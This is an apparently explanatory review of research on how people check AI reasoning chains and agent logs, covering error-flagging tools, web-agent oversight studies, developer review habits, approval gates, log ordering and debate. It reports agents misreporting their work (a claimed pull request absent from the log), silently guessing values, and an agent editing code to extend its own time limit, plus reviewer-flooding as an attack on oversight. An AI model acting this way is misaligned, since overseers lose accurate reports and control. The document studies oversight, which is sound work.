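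ReasonDiag then checks the claims in two ways. For facts, it searches the web for evidence and flags a claim if the sources contradict it, conflict with each other or can't be found. For logic, it translates a claim and its premises into formal statements, and a program called Z3 tests whether the claim follows from the premises. In the Hubble example, the web search should catch the wrong launch date, and the logic check should accept the subtraction. The logic check rejects any step that relies on an unstated assumption, so it could catch some of the omissions that Park and colleagues' readers missed. It will also flag harmless shortcuts.

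One view shows the whole chain as a row of circles, with flagged steps in red. Arcs connect each flagged step to the later steps that depend on it. A second view groups the steps into sections with short summaries. Clicking a flagged step shows the evidence against it or the premises it relies on, and the reader can still see the original text.

The researchers tested the automatic checks on 13 chains in which people had labelled 1,171 checkable sentences. On average, ReasonDiag flagged 80.1% of the real errors in a chain, but only 30.6% of its flags were correct. GPT-5 with a simple yes-or-no prompt found fewer errors (65.8%), but more of its flags were correct (43.2%). Chen and colleagues argue that dismissing a false flag is easier than searching a long chain for an unflagged error. This is reasonable as long as readers check the flags and don't treat unflagged steps as safe, since ReasonDiag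 misses about a fifth of the errors. Nearly half of the false flags arose because the tool had misjudged an earlier step, so a reader can sometimes dismiss several at once.

Sixteen people then used ReasonDiag to diagnose two faulty chains. One participant, a mathematics student, traced the error in a 97-step calculation to a subtraction in which the model had borrowed from the thousands column without reducing the digit there. On average, participants rated the tool 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps. One participant said it was less useful for working out why an error had happened, which still took a "fair amount of reasoning". The evaluation doesn't show that ReasonDiag improves detection, because nobody did the same tasks with plain text and the researchers reported ratings and interviews without counting how many errors people found.

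### Formats people like and formats that help

*ReTrace* (2025) shows why ratings are a poor substitute for measured performance. Eighteen people each read three chains written by DeepSeek-R1, one as plain text and one in each of two interactive displays. The displays grouped the steps into phases, such as an initial solution and later checking, and summarized each phase. Seventeen of the 18 people preferred one of the displays. With the displays, people wrote better summaries of the model's strategy and found the task easier. But they were no better at judging whether the answer was correct, which they did correctly in 17 of 18 cases with plain text and in 17 and 16 of 18 with the two displays. They were not significantly faster either.

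The problems were so easy that plain text left almost no room for improvement. One was to find the total number of clips sold by someone who sold 48 in April and half as many in May. The displays might help on harder problems, but their popularity isn't evidence that they would.

Designers can't tell from a format's popularity alone whether it will help people find errors. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, students who used the graph were the most satisfied and also scored highest, though each student rated only one interface. In Lim and colleagues' experiment, the most popular format was among the worst for locating errors, but the second most popular was the best.

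Zhou and colleagues' interfaces have the best evidence of improving error-finding. This result need not conflict with Lim and colleagues' finding that structure can hinder error-finding. Plan-and-Solve gives the reader extra text that might contain the error, while an interface that shows the existing steps one at a time, beside the facts of the problem, adds no new claims to check. If this explanation is right, developers would do better to ask the model for plain reasoning and display it better than to ask for a more elaborate format. No experiment has yet compared the two approaches directly.

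None of these studies measured whether an interface helps people find more errors in long chains than plain text does. The two that measured how well people locate errors used short solutions to problems that many participants could probably have solved themselves. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that people also miss errors in long logs of agents' actions.

The researchers also made errors common and asked people to look for them. About 43% of the solutions were faulty in Lim and colleagues' error-finding task, and 90% in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. An overseer, by contrast, may read hundreds of sound chains before meeting a faulty one, and may have stopped expecting one by then.

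## How people check the log of an agent's actions

To check a log entry that records an action, a reader has to look at the action's result, whereas a line of arithmetic can be checked by redoing it. In one study, a participant asked a web agent to order a pizza, garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. The participant could have caught the mistake by looking at the cart, but not by rereading the log.

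A reader of an agent's log can check some of the agent's claims against tool outputs and, often, screenshots. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared coding agents' closing reports with the logs and found that about 63% of the claims were about actions and 32% were about results, such as a fixed bug. To check a claimed action, a reader can look for the command that carried it out. One agent reported that it had created a pull request, a proposal to merge changes into shared code, but its log contained only commands for viewing an existing test run and some files. To check a claimed result, a reader needs a log entry in which the agent tested for that result, and the log may not contain one.

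As in chains of reasoning, omissions are harder to notice, because the log lists only the pages that the agent opened.

### Three errands for a web agent

The pizza order comes from the first of three studies that Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues report in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. The agent, Magentic-UI, displays its plan, a line of text for each action, and a summary of each group of actions. It shows a live view of the browser and screenshots beside this text, and the reader can open each screenshot from the matching action.

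In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time because people who use slow agents tend to do other things while they wait. The table leaves out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems.

| Task | Attempts with a wrong result |
|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to the cart | 1 of 9 |
| List all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
| Work out the saving from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

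In the aquarium task, a family with two adults and children aged five and two planned four visits in a year. The agent had to find the price of day tickets, multiply the family's total by four and subtract the cost of the passes. As an invented example, suppose an adult ticket costs $40, the older child's costs $30, the toddler gets in free and the passes cost $300. Four visits would cost 4 × $110 = $440, so the passes would save $140. If the agent can't find the older child's price and guesses $20, it will calculate 4 × $100 = $400 and report a saving of $100, which is $40 too low even though its method and arithmetic are right.

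The agent made this kind of guess in six of the attempts. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three reached the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Two participants noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Both asked for resident prices, but the agent failed to supply them.

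The failure rates in the table combine the agent's mistakes with people's failure to catch or repair them, so they don't measure how well people read logs. Three of six people noticed the guessed price, which is closer to a measure of detection, though six cases are very few. Some participants saw a fault and let it pass. One got five of the six tuna recipes and considered that "probably good enough". Another saw that the agent had not used the aquarium's official website and trusted it anyway. A better log would not have changed either decision, because both people already had the information.

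Participants found the text and screenshots long and repetitive, and one said it was hard to go back after missing the point where something happened. Several looked mainly at the final answer and opened the log only if the answer seemed odd. This is an efficient way to catch an absurd figure, but it can miss a plausible error, because a saving of $100 and one of $140 seem equally reasonable.

### Requirements and assumptions

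For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter displays of a finished run, made them by hand, and kept the full log available beside each one.

The flowchart shows the main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation display briefly justifies the answer in writing, with underlined phrases that the reader can click to see the supporting screenshots. The specification display lists requirements and assumptions separately. Requirements are conditions that a correct answer must meet, and each has a tick if the agent met it. Assumptions are choices that affected the answer but that nobody could easily have settled in advance. For the cancellations report, a requirement might be that every counted cancellation falls in March, and an assumption might be that the 24 undated cancellations fall outside March.

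Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, judged three answers with each display, two of which were wrong. Participants could say that an answer was correct or incorrect, or that they had too little information to tell. The researchers accepted this last response as right on some tasks.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average seconds per answer |
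|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 |

People did best with the specification display on both wrong and right answers, so they weren't just rejecting more answers. They also spent over two minutes longer on each answer than with the other displays, and the extra time may account for part of the improvement.

The comparison is weak because each display came with its own tasks. The wrong answers shown with the flowchart concerned hikes in Yellowstone and files of the dog genome, while those shown with the specification concerned gyms in New York and West Virginia. One pair may have been easier to check. The samples were also small, since the percentages for wrong answers represent 9, 12 and 15 correct judgments out of 23. Even if the tasks had been equally difficult and the judgments independent, a gap as large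 as that between 9 and 15 would occur by chance about 14% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test.

Participants' explanations of their decisions are more informative than the scores. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One explained that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". But a sensible plan shows only that the agent would have reached the right answer if every step had worked. In the aquarium task, a careful person would also "find the prices, multiply by four, subtract the passes", and this plan looks the same whether the agent found the child's price or guessed it. A flowchart draws attention to the plan and may leave out the detail that went wrong. Other participants accepted an answer because the display included evidence for it, and some participants missed information because they hadn't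 opened all the screenshots.

Removing the process wasn't a good solution either. With the specification display, one participant complained that the "context is very torn apart". People went back to the full log eight times with that display, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citations. Seeing the process can help people notice that the plan lacks a step. A participant checking the Yellowstone answer, which was supposed to list hikes recommended by people with children, noticed that the agent had no step for finding out whether a reviewer had children. But the process can also mislead people when the agent carries out a good plan badly.

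Participants particularly liked the list of assumptions because it showed them where the agent could have chosen differently. They also wanted displays to distinguish information that contradicted the answer from information the agent had failed to find. On average, they ranked the specification display highest overall and the full log lowest. But the eight participants who also ranked the displays by how useful they would be for checking put the full log first because of its detail.

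### More confidence, but no more errors caught

The third study combined the lists with the full log. In this display, clicking on a requirement or an assumption took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. Each requirement also had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with an ordinary log. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes for each answer and could search the web.

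The researchers reported differences as Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations, so that one can compare effects on time, accuracy and confidence:

> g = J × (average with new display − average with ordinary log) ÷ pooled standard deviation

J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate effects. For example, people who caught a wrong answer took an average of 229.6 seconds with the new display and 270.8 with the ordinary log. Dividing the difference of −41.2 seconds by the pooled standard deviation of about 61.7 gives −0.67, or −0.65 after the correction. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The accuracy figure below can be interpreted the same way, though it uses a slightly different standard deviation because it compares the same people under both conditions.

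| Measure | Ordinary log | New display | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Seconds taken to catch a wrong answer | 270.8 | 229.6 | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The small rise in accuracy came entirely from participants wrongly rejecting fewer right answers. The published percentages and averages imply that they rejected two right answers with the ordinary log and none with the new display, and caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each. In signal detection terms, the false-alarm rate fell and the hit rate stayed at 54%.

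The change in confidence may matter more. With the ordinary log, people's confidence averaged 5.05 when they accepted a right answer and 3.64 when they accepted a wrong one. An organisation could have used that gap to decide which approvals to send to a second reviewer. With the new display the averages were 4.71 and 4.82, so lower confidence was no longer a sign that an approval was wrong.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may be partly responsible. They filled in the lists from the agent's own account of its run, so a requirement received a green tick even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. The display made the agent's claims easier to find and read but didn't independently check them.

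Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to check, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and to miss errors elsewhere. One task was to find which members of Apple's board had not held top executive posts at their companies when they joined. The agent named one director and missed two others. Someone could confirm everything in the log about the director it named and still accept the wrong answer. One participant said they trusted that the agent had searched completely, "but I can't really check that".

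A study of twelve people is too small to show that the new display has no effect on accuracy. The confidence interval for accuracy runs from a medium-sized loss to a large gain, and the interval for speed includes zero. The interval for participants' confidence only just excludes zero, and it comes from one of several comparisons within the data. That comparison used 11 judgments per display, some from the same people, so they are less informative than judgments from 11 different people. A small study is better at revealing how people make mistakes, and participants in both the second and third studies gave the same explanation, that the process looked reasonable.

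The participants may have been unusually careful. Many redid the task themselves in the browser, though some said they wouldn't do so in everyday use. This extra checking could have hidden a difference between the displays. On the other hand, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote the lists by hand, and a program that generated them might make mistakes.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested how well models can produce something like the list of assumptions. They collected 100 sessions in which a developer had objected to a coding agent's decision, gave eight models only the record from before the objection, and asked them to identify the decision the developer should have checked. The models scored between 0.26 and 0.51 from the original record, and between 0.28 and 0.52 when software had first organised the record into a graph of linked actions. A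 reader who relied on these models to list an agent's assumptions would therefore often miss the important one. The scores may understate the models' usefulness, because developers don't object to every questionable decision, and a model may have identified another that also deserved attention.

### How developers check coding agents

People who use agents at work have less time for checking than participants in an experiment. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of them used coding agents daily. The developers set limits before a task, planned it with the agent, occasionally watched the agent work, and reviewed the result. They talked most about reviewing the result, for which they used four kinds of shortcut.

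Many people treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done. One, who looked at the plan and the final result, said, "I don't care what it does in between." But Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that coding agents often abandon planned steps. The flowchart seemed to encourage the same mistake of trusting the plan.

Others relied on tests. They took code that passed to be correct and used any failures to decide where to look. This is a better shortcut than trusting the plan, because running a test produces evidence that the agent did not write. But it depends on whether the agent ran the tests and on how good they are, and developers sometimes leave writing them to the agent.

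Developers also commonly spot-checked, skimming summaries, lists of functions and the agent's explanations for anything out of place. One described comparing an agent's work with its stated reasoning to see that it "did the right thing based on what it said". This can reveal an action that doesn't match its explanation, but not a mistake that appears in both. Some asked the agent to draw a diagram of how data moved through the new code. A diagram can make a large change easier to understand, but the agent can also describe its work wrongly in the diagram.

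In unfamiliar areas, developers tended to trust the agent because they couldn't do much else. One released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He had read all of the code and said the lines "looked legit". The log and the code gave him all the evidence, but he didn't know enough to judge it. Another developer gave the same prompt to two different agents and felt more confident if they agreed. Agreement is useful if the agents tend to make different mistakes, but two agents that both fail to open the same page can give the same wrong answer.

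How much the developers checked depended on what was at stake. One who worked on a large existing system said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to how much there was to review, and for a throwaway prototype that seems right. The interviews can't show how many errors each shortcut misses, because nobody checked the developers' reviews against known faults. Twelve of the 17 also worked at the same company as the researchers, and most had generous access to tools.

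Attention can also fade during a single task. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite a study by Catalan and colleagues in which four software engineers became less mentally engaged as the task went on and overlooked details of the assistant's output. A sample of four is too small to show how common this is. When an agent revises its code, developers often feel they have to review everything again, so a reviewer may be least attentive when a late change introduces a fault.

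### Watching, approving and reviewing afterwards

An overseer who watches an agent live can stop it before it does damage, but the developers rarely watched live. They gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly, so they could wait for the result. When they did notice a problem, correcting the agent partway through often didn't work. One developer preferred to stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and start again.

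Live supervision had clearer benefits in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of websites designed to trick visitors, for example with hidden terms or misleading default choices. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the trick when they supervised an agent. Much of the improvement came from caution, as participants often ended the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. Stopping this readily helps on a manipulative website but would interrupt a lot of harmless work on an honest one. Eight participants also said they had to switch between the agent's written plan and the browser, and often missed actions because the page changed so quickly.

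In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 people oversaw agents on live websites using four strategies, which differed in how much people delegated and how closely they stayed involved. The choice of strategy affected how often people encountered problematic actions more reliably than it affected their ability to correct them. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions, but people weren't correspondingly better at intervening when one occurred. Whether they intervened depended partly on whether they recognised that the moment called for a judgment.

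Drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh (2026) similarly argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that a pause button is useless unless people can tell what the agent has done and when to press it. They add that a very reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people grow complacent. The second and third web-agent studies could hardly have shown this, because at least half the answers that people judged were wrong.

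An agent can pause before a step such as a payment or deletion and let a person accept or reject it, so nobody has to watch continuously. Participants in the first web-agent study also wanted to be able to suggest an alternative. The hard part is deciding which steps should require approval. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that too many requests can make an agent less safe because reviewers tire, and that an attacker could exploit this by flooding them with requests.

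Most systems ask for approval when an action is risky or hard to undo. This is sensible, but it misses many of the errors in these studies, such as guessing a child's ticket price or leaving 24 rows out of a count, because they aren't dangerous. An approval request before a payment shows the person what the agent is about to buy, but not necessarily the choices that led to it. The people supervising agents on manipulative websites complained that their agent had chosen between several valid options without consulting them before it asked them to confirm sensitive steps such as placing an order.

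A reviewer who waits until the end can read at their own speed, compare entries far apart in the log and check the final result against outside evidence. But by then the agent has already acted, which matters much more if it deleted a database than if it compiled a list of recipes. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) therefore recommends logging and later checks for low-risk steps such as opening pages, and a preview or explicit approval for actions with serious consequences. It also suggests making agents prefer actions that people can undo, such as saving a draft or moving a file to a recycling bin, so that people can still repair any damage they find in a later review. Later review may be good enough for most coding work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite an analysis by Tang and colleagues of 20,574 coding sessions, in which most of the conflicts between agents and developers wasted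 effort and reduced trust but did no damage.

Overseers can also prevent some errors by setting limits before the agent starts, which Passi and Singh call steering. The agent must not be able to change these limits. When the company Sakana AI tested an agent for scientific research in 2024, some experiments exceeded the time allowed, and the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of shortening the experiments.

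Limits and plans can't cover choices that nobody foresees, such as what to do when a price is missing from a website. Participants in the first web-agent study liked the agent's clarifying questions, and two of them wanted it to ask them all at once. For instance, after reading the aquarium's website, the agent could have paused once to ask whether the family lived in Washington, which days they would visit, and what to do about the child's price. Answering would have taken about a minute, and one of the questions was about the guess that led to six of the ten wrong answers.

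## How the order of entries and of reading changes the check

The web agent in those studies worked alone, so the obvious order for its log was the order in which it acted. When several agents work at once, someone has to decide how to combine their entries into a record that a person can follow, and that decision affects whether overseers can tell what led to what. Overseers also choose the order in which they read the record, which affects what they already believe when they reach the evidence.

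### Replies separated from their questions

Text chat and email lack the fixed order of turns that Clark and Brennan described in speech. In *Interactional coherence in CMC*, Herring (1999) surveyed research on computer-mediated communication (CMC) and found that other messages often came between a message and its reply, exchanges overlapped, and discussions drifted off topic.

A chat system posts messages in the order it receives them, whatever they respond to, so other messages can come between a message and its reply. According to *CMC*, a set of notes on the subject, this becomes more likely as more people take part. One message may also answer several others, and many messages get no answer.

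*Conversation Trees and Threaded Chats* (Smith, Cadiz and Burkhalter, 2000) gives an example of a chat reply that appears under the wrong message. Larry remarks that the group needs to work on its interview skills. James asks who is conducting the interviews, and the next line is Scott's "Yes", although Scott is agreeing with Larry. Larry answers James two lines later. Someone in the chat might notice that James's and Scott's messages appeared almost together, so one couldn't be a reply to the other, but a person reading a log without times can't see that.

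Timestamps can help a reader tell whether a message responds to the one before it. Woerner, Yates and Orlikowski (2006), in *Conversational Coherence in Instant Messaging and Getting Work Done*, studied 8,271 messages from a small software team. In one exchange, Frank told Sam to go easier on a client. Eight seconds later, Sam wrote that he was going to bed and described his plans for the next day. Sam probably wasn't avoiding the subject, because both men were likely typing at the same time. He apologized 81 seconds after Frank's message, with three other messages in between.

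Pairs recovered quickly from such mix-ups. Groups of three or four had more trouble getting their conversations back in order, although the team repaired most disruptions within ten messages. Its members opened a separate window for each conversation, gave each person a colour, and put off-topic remarks in brackets. These habits helped them at the time but may not help a later reader, since a printed log loses the colours and a remark in one window may depend on something said in another. When the researchers combined the saved files, they had to delete 1,315 duplicate lines, presumably because the software had saved group conversations once for each participant. An investigator who merges several agents' logs could similarly count one message several times.

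A conversation is easier to follow when one person directs it. Herring's *Pedagogical Implications of Synchronous Computer Chat* (1999) compared online pharmacy classes with a social chat group. More than three-quarters of the messages in the classes stayed strictly on topic, but only about half did in the social chat. The teachers asked most of the questions and kept returning to their lesson plans. The groups also had different purposes, so the teachers may not explain the whole difference. Still, the comparison gives some reason to expect a log to be easier to follow when one agent assigns the work and collects the results than when many agents write to each other freely.

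### Keeping replies with their questions

Smith and colleagues built a program called Threaded Chat to keep related messages together. Users clicked on a message and typed a reply beneath it, so the conversation formed a tree. The researchers tested it with 70 people in 18 groups of three or four. Each group had 20 minutes to discuss and rank three job candidates. Every member had different information about the candidates, so nobody could work out the correct ranking alone. The groups did this three times with different candidates, using Threaded Chat, a standard chat program and a third program from a separate study.

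| Measure | Threaded Chat | Standard chat |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking score (out of 5) | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| Satisfaction in first session (1 to 7) | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| Messages per person | 21.1 | 34.1 |

The ranking scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly liked Threaded Chat less. New messages could appear anywhere in the tree, so users had to keep scanning the screen. The program was also an early version with basic faults, such as lines that ran off the edge. People wrote much less with threads, though their messages were about the same length in both programs. Smith and colleagues suggest that threads may have made the conversation more efficient, but replying also took more clicks, which could have discouraged people from writing.

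Threads may work better for people who read the transcript later than they did for the participants. One participant found it easy to review what the group had said about a candidate without scrolling around. Smith and colleagues expected threaded transcripts to be easier to understand, but they did not test this. The groups also discussed only one decision, so they had fewer tangled conversations than a busy chat room would.

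A thread can mislead if someone puts a message in the wrong place, as one user did after forgetting to click on the question. Threaded Chat also let people move, edit and delete messages, and whoever started a branch could delete the replies to it. These features may be convenient in a meeting, but an investigator needs the original entries and their times stored unchanged, with threads only as a way of viewing the log.

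### Six entries in three orders

Suppose the report agent in the cancellations example had asked a database agent to find the missing dates. The report agent works from a copy of the cancellations file. The database agent can look up dates in the billing records and add them to the company's database.

| Entry | Time | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:02 | Report | Opens a copy of the file: 412 rows, 24 undated |
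| 2 | 09:14:09 | Report | Asks the database agent to date the 24 rows |
| 3 | 09:14:12 | Database | Adds the dates to the database; nine are in March |
| 4 | 09:14:15 | Report | Counts the March rows in its copy: 131 |
| 5 | 09:14:18 | Database | Sends a message that the rows now have dates |
| 6 | 09:14:20 | Report | Answers that 131 customers cancelled in March |

The correct figure is 140, because nine of the undated cancellations belong to March. How the log viewer arranges the entries may affect whether a reviewer notices the mistake.

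| View | Arrangement | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Clock time | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | What had happened by 09:14:20? |
| Thread | March figure: 1, 4, 6; missing dates: 2, 3, 5 | Did the request for dates get a reply? |
| Cause | 1 → 4 → 6; 1 → 2 → 3 → 5 | What did the answer depend on? |

In clock order, the database agent adds the dates three seconds before the report agent counts the rows, so a reader could easily conclude that 131 includes all the March cancellations. The thread view shows that the request for dates got a prompt and successful reply. This helps someone checking whether the agents dealt with the gap, but that reader may assume the report agent used the dates. The causal view shows that the count came from the copy opened at entry 1 and that nothing connects the new dates to the answer.

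Computer scientists use a rule called "happened before" to work out which events could have influenced others in a system with many machines. Event *a* happened before event *b*, written *a* → *b*, if at least one of these is true:

- The same process produced both, and *a* came first.
- *a* was the sending of a message, and *b* was its receipt.
- Another event *c* connects them, so that *a* → *c* and *c* → *b*.

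If neither event happened before the other, they are concurrent, and neither could have influenced the other through the system. Entries 3 and 4 are concurrent, even though their times differ by three seconds. A shared file would count as a message, because one agent can write to it and another can read it. If the report agent had counted the rows in the live database, entry 3 could have affected the count.

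The rule can exclude some influences, but it can't prove that any occurred. We know entry 2 happened before entry 4 because the same agent produced both, yet the count would have been 131 even if the agent had never asked for the dates. An investigator can test whether an entry made a difference by removing or changing it and running the agent again, much as Levy and colleagues did with sentences of reasoning.

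Entry 5 is harder to judge because the model may already have been writing its answer when the message arrived, two seconds before the answer. If the scaffold assembled the model's input at 09:14:16, the message came too late to be included. A reviewer therefore needs a record of what went into each model call, which message each reply answered, and which version of a file each agent read. Timestamps alone can't supply these links, and clocks on different machines may differ. If the database agent's clock were five seconds slow, entry 3 would appear to come two seconds before the request that prompted it.

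### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who sees the answer 131 before opening the file may look for ways 131 could be right. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one considers. Several experiments have tested whether asking people for their own judgment first reduces this effect.

In Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), members of the public used an algorithm's risk estimates to predict outcomes for criminal defendants and loan applicants. The experiment presented the estimates in several ways, and in one version people recorded their own prediction before seeing the algorithm's. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues describe the resulting gain in accuracy as marginal and add that an earlier, similar experiment by Fogliato and others found no difference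 between the two orders. In every version of Green and Chen's experiment, people misjudged both their own accuracy and the algorithm's, and they did not adjust their reliance on the algorithm to suit its performance.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found a larger effect on wrong suggestions. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove on three-quarters of the questions. In the simpler designs, people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Three other designs were meant to make people think: one asked for their own answer first, another made them wait 30 seconds, and a third showed the suggestion only if they clicked a button. The table shows people's choices of which ingredient to remove.

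| Result | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Designs that prompt thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

Prompting people to think reduced their overreliance on the AI, but when the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people who had no AI. The three designs that prompted thinking did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting.

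The thinking designs also left overall accuracy almost unchanged. When the AI's suggestion was correct, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw it immediately and about 67% of the time with the thinking designs, based on the averages in the table. This loss was smaller than the gain on wrong suggestions, but correct suggestions were three times as common. If people's accuracy on each kind of suggestion stayed the same and the AI were wrong only 5% of the time, the thinking designs would lower overall accuracy from about 69% to 65%. That could still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

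People rated the thinking designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. They also tended to do worse on the AI's mistakes when they trusted the system more, so a design they find comfortable may protect them less from those mistakes. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* cites a review of more than 100 studies in which people generally preferred to avoid mental effort. Organisations may therefore struggle to keep reviewers using a method that requires more effort.

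Buçinca and colleagues also concluded that the thinking designs helped people who enjoy mental effort more than they helped other people, but this depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, the designs raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy such effort, and from 3% to 6% among the rest. For choosing which ingredient to remove, the gains were closer, at 21 and 17 percentage points respectively.

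Another way to make people think, besides asking for a first answer, is to give them only part of an explanation. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports that this reduced people's reliance on wrong suggestions when they looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected short texts.

### When experts answer first

Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists examine 40 X-rays of dogs and decide which of 33 possible findings were present in each. Some saw the AI's assessment together with the X-ray. Others recorded their own findings first, then saw the AI's assessment and could change their answers.

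The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's answer agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. They rarely changed their findings after seeing that the AI disagreed. The extra step did not make the task longer, but these radiologists found the AI less useful.

Radiologists who saw the AI's assessment immediately agreed with it more, which made them slightly more accurate because the AI was more accurate than they were. The gain was small because they also followed its mistakes. For critical or life-threatening findings, the order barely affected how closely radiologists followed the AI. The researchers used majority votes from earlier panels of radiologists as the correct answers and deliberately chose many images on which those panels had disagreed. Some differences in accuracy may therefore reflect disagreement between experts more than clear mistakes.

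These radiologists may have become anchored to their own first answers instead of the AI's. People can be reluctant to abandon a judgment they have put effort into or committed to. Answering first protects an overseer's judgment from the AI's influence, but this helps only if the judgment is good enough or the overseer will revise it when the evidence is against it.

Radiologists who answered first were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. This is worrying for oversight because disagreeing with an AI system is a sensible reason for a reviewer to involve someone else. An organisation could automatically send every important disagreement to a second person rather than leaving the decision to the reviewer.

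### Holding back the suspect's profile

Forensic scientists have a stricter version of this method, called sequential unmasking. A DNA sample from a crime scene may be faint or contain material from several people, so the analyst has to decide which signals are real. An analyst who already knows the suspect's profile may accept a doubtful signal because it matches and dismiss another because it doesn't. The interpretation then appears to confirm the match, even though knowing the suspect's profile influenced it.

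With sequential unmasking, the analyst interprets the crime-scene sample and records the result before being shown the suspect's profile for comparison. The analyst may be allowed to revise the interpretation, but has to explain the change, and the original stays on file. This differs from the X-ray experiment because the procedure controls which evidence the analyst sees as well as when the analyst sees someone else's conclusion.

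Critics object that examiners sometimes need background information to choose a suitable test or to understand how a sample was damaged. Supporters can answer that the laboratory can release information when the analyst needs it for a particular task, while still holding back a confession or a detective's opinion. The procedure still requires someone to decide which facts are necessary and when to release them, which can be difficult in a small laboratory. A first interpretation can also be wrong even if nobody has influenced it.

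For the cancellations report, a reviewer could first read the manager's request and the original file, write down how to treat the undated rows, and then read the agent's reasoning and answer. The reviewer would see verdicts from other people and AI systems last. Starting with the agent's log would be less effective because the log contains only the evidence the agent looked for.

### Which orders have been tried on AI records

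Researchers have tested the web-agent display sorted by requirement and assumption, and Sun and colleagues' graph of linked actions, directly on agents' records, but neither clearly helped readers find faults. A causal view like the one in the invented example could still help, because these tests differed from it. The web-agent display wasn't arranged by cause, and Sun and colleagues' readers were models looking for questionable decisions rather than people tracing where a figure came from.

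Applying the other findings to AI records depends on analogy. Smith and colleagues studied human chat, as did Boyce and colleagues, who found that readers understood conversations better in their original order. The experiments on answering first used risk estimates, meals and X-rays, where the AI gave a short suggestion and a person could form an opinion fairly quickly. Sequential unmasking comes from the examination of physical evidence.

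The difference in effort matters most when an AI system has done work that would take a person days. Nguyen could compare the agent's paper with his own, but a reviewer who hasn't studied the question can't produce a comparable answer before reading the agent's. Such a reviewer may find it more practical to write down beforehand what a good answer must include and which choices could change the result, such as the price of a child's ticket in the aquarium task.

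In a fair test, everyone would review the same logs, some faulty and some sound. The only difference would be whether they saw the final answer before or after the evidence. Researchers would count false alarms as well as missed errors.

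## What a judge can check in a debate or cross-examination

A reviewer who can't reproduce an AI system's work may still be able to judge an argument about it. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question, and that a human judge then decide which of them gave the most true and useful information. They hoped lies would be harder to defend than to refute. If one debater misdescribes a data file, the other can point to a row that contradicts the description, and the judge has to check only that row.

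To test this, researchers usually assign one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one, and choose a judge who lacks the text or the expertise to tell which is which. They compare debate with consultancy, in which a consultant argues for one answer and responds to the judge's questions. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, designed consultancy as a worst case, in which the consultant has a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge of a consultancy. But everyday assistants are presumably right more than half the time, so judges' accuracy in these experiments doesn't show how often people go wrong with an ordinary chatbot.

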